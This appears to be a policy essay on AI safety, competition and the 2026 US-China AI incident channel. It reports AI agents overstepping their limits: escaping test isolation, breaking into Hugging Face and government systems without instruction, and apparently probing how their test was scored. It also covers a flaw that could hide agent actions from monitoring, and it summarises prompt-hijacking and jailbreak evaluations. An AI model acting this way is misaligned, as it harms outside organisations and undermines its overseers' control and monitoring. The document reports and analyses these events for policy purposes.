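Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* admits that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

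It is unknown whether haste caused this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts the break-in among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The agents escaped during a safety test, so OpenAI's mistake was poor containment, not a skipped test. There is some evidence that it could have done better with more time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that when OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, they found unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI made the necessary repairs within eleven days, and it could presumably have done the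 same exercise before July.

But OpenAI may have failed to do so because it underestimated its models, rather than because a competitor was close behind. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents, and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some American government websites. Competition between the two companies could explain their similar failures, but so could models improving faster than either company expected.

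### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response to the break-in is good evidence against a simple race to the bottom. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

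OpenAI paused training a second time around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that in one case the agents found digital keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now trains its most advanced models without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company expects to need more pauses.

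The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests. In November OpenAI said it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

The pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only 16 days after announcing the first pause. Politicians were also demanding action, so OpenAI may have feared investigations and lawsuits as much as it feared its own models. It is also unclear how strict the new standards are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that companies should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. However, it treats a full safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, as an aspiration.

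Still, OpenAI shelved a new flagship model, at least for a few weeks, though no law required it to and the pause must have reduced its sales. The company says that pausing hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In many of the formal models, a company in this position keeps racing.

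### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what badly behaved agents could do. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

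Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek coordination with China. An agreement among the companies would make it easier for each of them to slow down, but competitors who jointly hold back a product may break American antitrust law.

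Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, and he wants tighter chip controls to lengthen that lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that slowing down conflicts with widening the lead. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a laggard may sprint while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, rather than when it has fewer chips. This is a good reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing. Chip controls may still be useful, since a laggard with too few chips might not close the gap even by sprinting.

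The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

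The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's support for chip controls made it easy to read the essay that way. American critics, however, attacked the proposal as a gift to China.

### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that this stage won't start before January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), no safety incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal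 vulnerabilities and is moving over 100 more people to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". How substantial it is depends on the rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic therefore has more to fear from Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, than from DeepSeek.

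Critics doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. The company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, eleven days before announcing the delay. Strict rules can also protect established companies against newcomers that can't afford to comply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains instead that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it tries to improve the industry's standards.

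The proposal may still be right despite the conflict of interest, but the conflict makes actions better evidence than essays. The delay appears to be a real sacrifice, although outsiders can't tell how ready Anthropic was to start in November. It also fits the February 2026 policy, under which Anthropic is more willing to stop when it is ahead. The formal models predict that a leader will behave this way, and the delay gives little reassurance about what Anthropic would do if it fell behind.

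Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference probably reflects, at least in part, how much longer he thinks a company could wait if its rivals had to wait too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rules out stopping altogether, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

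### The rules that governments added

California and New York passed AI safety laws despite the argument about competition with China. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, three days after his remark about brakes. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the White House also told AI companies to secure their systems. The administration seems willing to demand better security as long as it doesn't have to limit the pace of development.

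In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its models and systems. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators, so this might be an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's good practice. But the decision could also be due to OpenAI's commitments under the accord, which the company cites, or to political pressure after the summer's incidents.

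### American tests of Chinese models

Public evidence about safety at Chinese laboratories comes largely from tests of their finished models. The best known of these is CAISI's evaluation of September 2025, which also measured Communist Party narratives. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, including some of resistance to attack. The results for R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, were poor:

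- **Hijacking.** The testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent was working on. Agents using the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using American frontier models.
- **Jailbreaking.** The testers made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting around a model's refusals. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

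CAISI's interest in promoting American AI is relevant to these findings too, and the commerce secretary presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The test would also exaggerate the difference between the models if the American companies had already trained theirs to resist the trick that CAISI used. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its service. That is the right test for an open-weight model, but it doesn't measure how safe DeepSeek's service is.

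DeepSeek's Nature paper on R1 is broadly consistent with this. The company rated the model's safety as moderate without its filters, similar to GPT-4o's, and better with them.

Newer government evaluations are less useful on this question because UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 but not its safeguards. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers didn't name. Kimi K3's weaker ability makes it less dangerous but doesn't show that Moonshot was careful. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are more relevant. It refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, which suggests that DeepSeek isn't the only lab with weak safeguards.

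*Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. This would help companies decide whether to install the model, but three days is even less time than OpenAI reportedly gave its testers in 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. A Chinese editor who introduced a translation of *Red Lines* dismissed its list of threats as lobbying for the suppression of China.

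### What Chinese laboratories and regulators do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. They have published much less about the results than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in July 2025 and gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. Meta and xAI got a D, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and relies heavily on published documents, so a company that tests in private gets a low grade. Even so, the range of grades among the American companies shows that nationality only partly explains the results.

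Small staffs may also explain some of the difference. Qian writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A company that small might neglect safeguards even without an American rival. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, about as long as OpenAI's first pause.

Chinese law requires more before a launch than American law does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register the service before offering the Chinese public any generative AI that could influence public opinion. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. By March 2025, companies had registered 346 services.

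These rules limit what Chinese companies can release. But the tests put political content first, followed by matters such as discrimination and privacy, and a model can pass them and still help a hacker. The rules also don't cover services that are available only outside China. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have also warned about AI's threats to security and governance. The binding rules, however, do little about hacking or the misuse of biology.

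### Why the cause is hard to establish

Every frontier developer has rivals, as did every player in the racing experiment, so there is no developer without rivals to compare them with. Such a developer might also cut its tests short, either to earn money sooner or because it was overconfident.

Commercial and national rivalry are difficult to separate. A company that talks about China when it lobbies Congress may be worried mainly about Google when it sets a release date. Researchers could compare how companies behave after a strong Chinese release and after a strong American one, but companies publish very little of the information this would require: how long testers had with each model, which problems remained at release, and whether managers overruled anyone.

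Outsiders' access is improving but still limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic says RAND made the security assessments reported in December without access to Anthropic's systems.

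Competition has made OpenAI and Anthropic less willing to make binding safety commitments in advance, since both have made their safety policies depend partly on what rivals do. This evidence is not enough to show a race to the bottom. The rivals in the documented cases were mostly American or unspecified, and fear of China has influenced arguments about regulation more than it has influenced these policies. There is evidence that Chinese laboratories have weak safeguards, but almost none about why.

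Both American companies slowed down in 2026 despite competition, but the industry's biggest changes came only after agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Companies that wait for an accident before changing can learn from one that does limited damage, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but they would not have that chance if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

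## The US-China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

An AI agent that escapes from a test can end up in any country's networks, and a rival may mistake it for an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep discussing AI's risks and to set up an incident channel, through which either government can warn the other of a serious event involving AI. They have published very little about how either arrangement will work.

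### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement demanded little of either side, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine and there was no way to check compliance.

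Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, where the American treasury secretary, Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting mainly about trade. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

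China's commerce ministry called the dialogue the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Attaching AI to the trade talks helps because those officials meet often and have direct access to both presidents. But it also means that safety is negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, so either side could withhold cooperation on one issue to win concessions on another.

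### The two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House announced the results that night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own account the next day, which Xinhua summarises in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
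| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The American and Chinese accounts agree except on the name. The White House claims that both leaders chose to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference would matter only if an American official read "super intelligence" in its older sense, which might exclude today's hacking agents.

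The White House also wants to keep the arrangement small. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China has been asking for rules made through the United Nations, so a bilateral channel is closer to what the White House wants.

### What a working channel needs

A warning has to pass through several hands before it is useful:

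1. The company has to notice the incident and report it to its own government. This is partly settled. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring such reports. California gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but doesn't require them to tell Washington. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of critical infrastructure one hour, though officials didn't write them with escaped agents in mind.
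2. The government has to decide whether the incident meets an agreed threshold. There isn't one yet.
3. Named staff have to send the warning, and named staff on the other side have to be awake to receive it. Neither government has said who they are. Triolo suggests technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
4. The receiving government has to judge whether the warning is true and decide what to do. This isn't settled either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

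The threshold for a warning is probably the hardest of these to negotiate. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but also many more of them, and each would reveal something about a company's mistakes to the rival. A warning under Chan's might come after the damage. A sensible compromise would be to require a warning when an agent is active in the other country's networks and its developer can't stop it, even if it has done no harm.

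### An escaped agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing a hacking agent, and a mistake in the settings lets it reach the internet. The agent takes over servers in a Chinese hospital to get more computing power, and the hospital loses its patient records and has to turn ambulances away.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

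In the imagined case, the hospital would probably notice before the company did. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. Chinese investigators would meanwhile trace the traffic to a server in the United States and find ordinary hacking tools, as they would expect to after an attack by American spies.

So the first useful message might well be a question from Beijing, but Bessent has described the channel only as a way to send warnings. A duty to answer questions within a few hours would be at least as valuable as warnings, because the American government could then ask its companies to check their logs for the hospital's internet address.

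If the company finds the agent and Washington sends a warning, Chinese officials still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call it an accident. Washington could make the warning more believable by including the time the test began, the addresses the agent used and instructions for removing it, which the hospital's technicians could compare with their own records. Shutting the agent down at a time announced in advance would be stronger evidence, though a deliberate attacker could do that too.

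But those details could also reveal how American companies test their models and which software flaws the models have information about. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust might prevent even that.

If the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model, a warning might never come, because the developer would have no logs to check. A channel that relies on companies' reports would therefore work much better for closed models, which are mostly American. China would receive more warnings than it sent, and some people in Washington would probably take that as proof that Beijing was hiding something.

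### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the countries were still setting up the direct channel. China's public summary of the September agreement doesn't mention testing before release, so the exchange on testing may have been only an American hope.

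Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would prevent some incidents instead of only reporting them, but the Trump administration would have to discuss with Beijing the kind of duties it resists at home.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, whereas the second would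 let the drone choose on its own once a general had approved the operation.

No written text confirms the agreement on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was in none of the statements released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but Centrum.cz points out that the account doesn't mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents may well have agreed on something, but the public evidence for a military commitment is one American official's television interview.

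It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that officials were preparing it under the trade consultations. No account of the meeting is available, so they may have postponed it or met quietly. The White House could also argue that it met its own deadline by discussing AI in Shenzhen.

### Modest expectations

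Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees some value in talking, because it could help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, though she told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

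Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two presidents' personal diplomacy. His view is harder to accept while the channel has no staff.

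McGuire's low expectations look about right. Bessent argued in the same interview about military AI that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the two countries can keep competing and still use an incident channel, as long as both prefer an awkward phone call to an unnecessary crisis.

### Which dangers the channel could cover

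Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Who is behind a deliberate attack also matters, because a government will not report its own.

Cyber accidents suit the channel best, since the sender wants the other side to know that it meant no harm. Criminal attacks come next. A gang with an AI agent could hit hospitals and banks in either country, and either government could pass on the gang's internet addresses without admitting to anything. But some gangs may have ties to a security service, so each side would wonder whether the other was protecting its own hackers.

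The channel can do very little about espionage. No government will warn its rival about an intrusion it is carrying out, and the victim may prefer to watch the intruders rather than reveal that it has found them. American officials could use the channel to complain about the alleged Chinese breaches of federal agencies, but they can already do that through an embassy. The channel might still help if spies lost control of an AI agent and it began to damage a power grid. The spies' government would then have to choose between admitting the intrusion and risking retaliation for sabotage.

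The channel would suit some biological warnings better than others. Both countries would want to know if someone had used AI to design a pathogen and was trying to order the DNA, and a warning about a suspicious customer would embarrass neither government. After the arguments over Covid, a government would find it much harder to send a warning about a leak from its own laboratory. That warning might also go to the wrong officials, because it isn't clear at first whether AI had anything to do with an outbreak. Countries normally report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, which the United States left in January 2026.

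Propaganda hardly fits the incident channel. Fake accounts operate over months, so there is seldom an urgent event to report, and the government behind them will deny responsibility. Beijing and Washington also disagree about which foreign messages are illegitimate. The exception is a convincing fake that could start a crisis, such as a video of a Chinese general announcing a blockade of Taiwan. A quick denial from Beijing would be very useful in that case, although a military hotline would probably be a better way to send it.

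### Earlier hotlines

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was a teletype link for written messages, not a telephone. Washington and Moscow opened it in 1963, after letters between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

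The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model. It set a threshold for notification: each side promised to tell the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanently staffed centres to exchange notifications. The complete arrangement took 24 years to build, and it covered weapons that governments owned and counted. Private companies, by contrast, run most of the AI agents that could cause an incident, and nobody has a list of those agents.

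The military lines between the United States and China have a worse record. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to resume military talks only in November 2023. Beijing had treated contact as a favour it could withdraw, so the lines were least reliable when the risk of misunderstanding was highest.

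Military contacts have improved. The two armed forces held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and their officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai while Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Global Times (2026). China's foreign ministry said in September that the two sides would also sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

The AI dialogue passed a small test when the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington's new chip restrictions. A harder test may come when the trade truce expires in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension then. The two governments could protect the incident channel by separating it from the dialogue, so that technicians would keep answering messages even if ministers stopped meeting, but neither has publicly proposed this.
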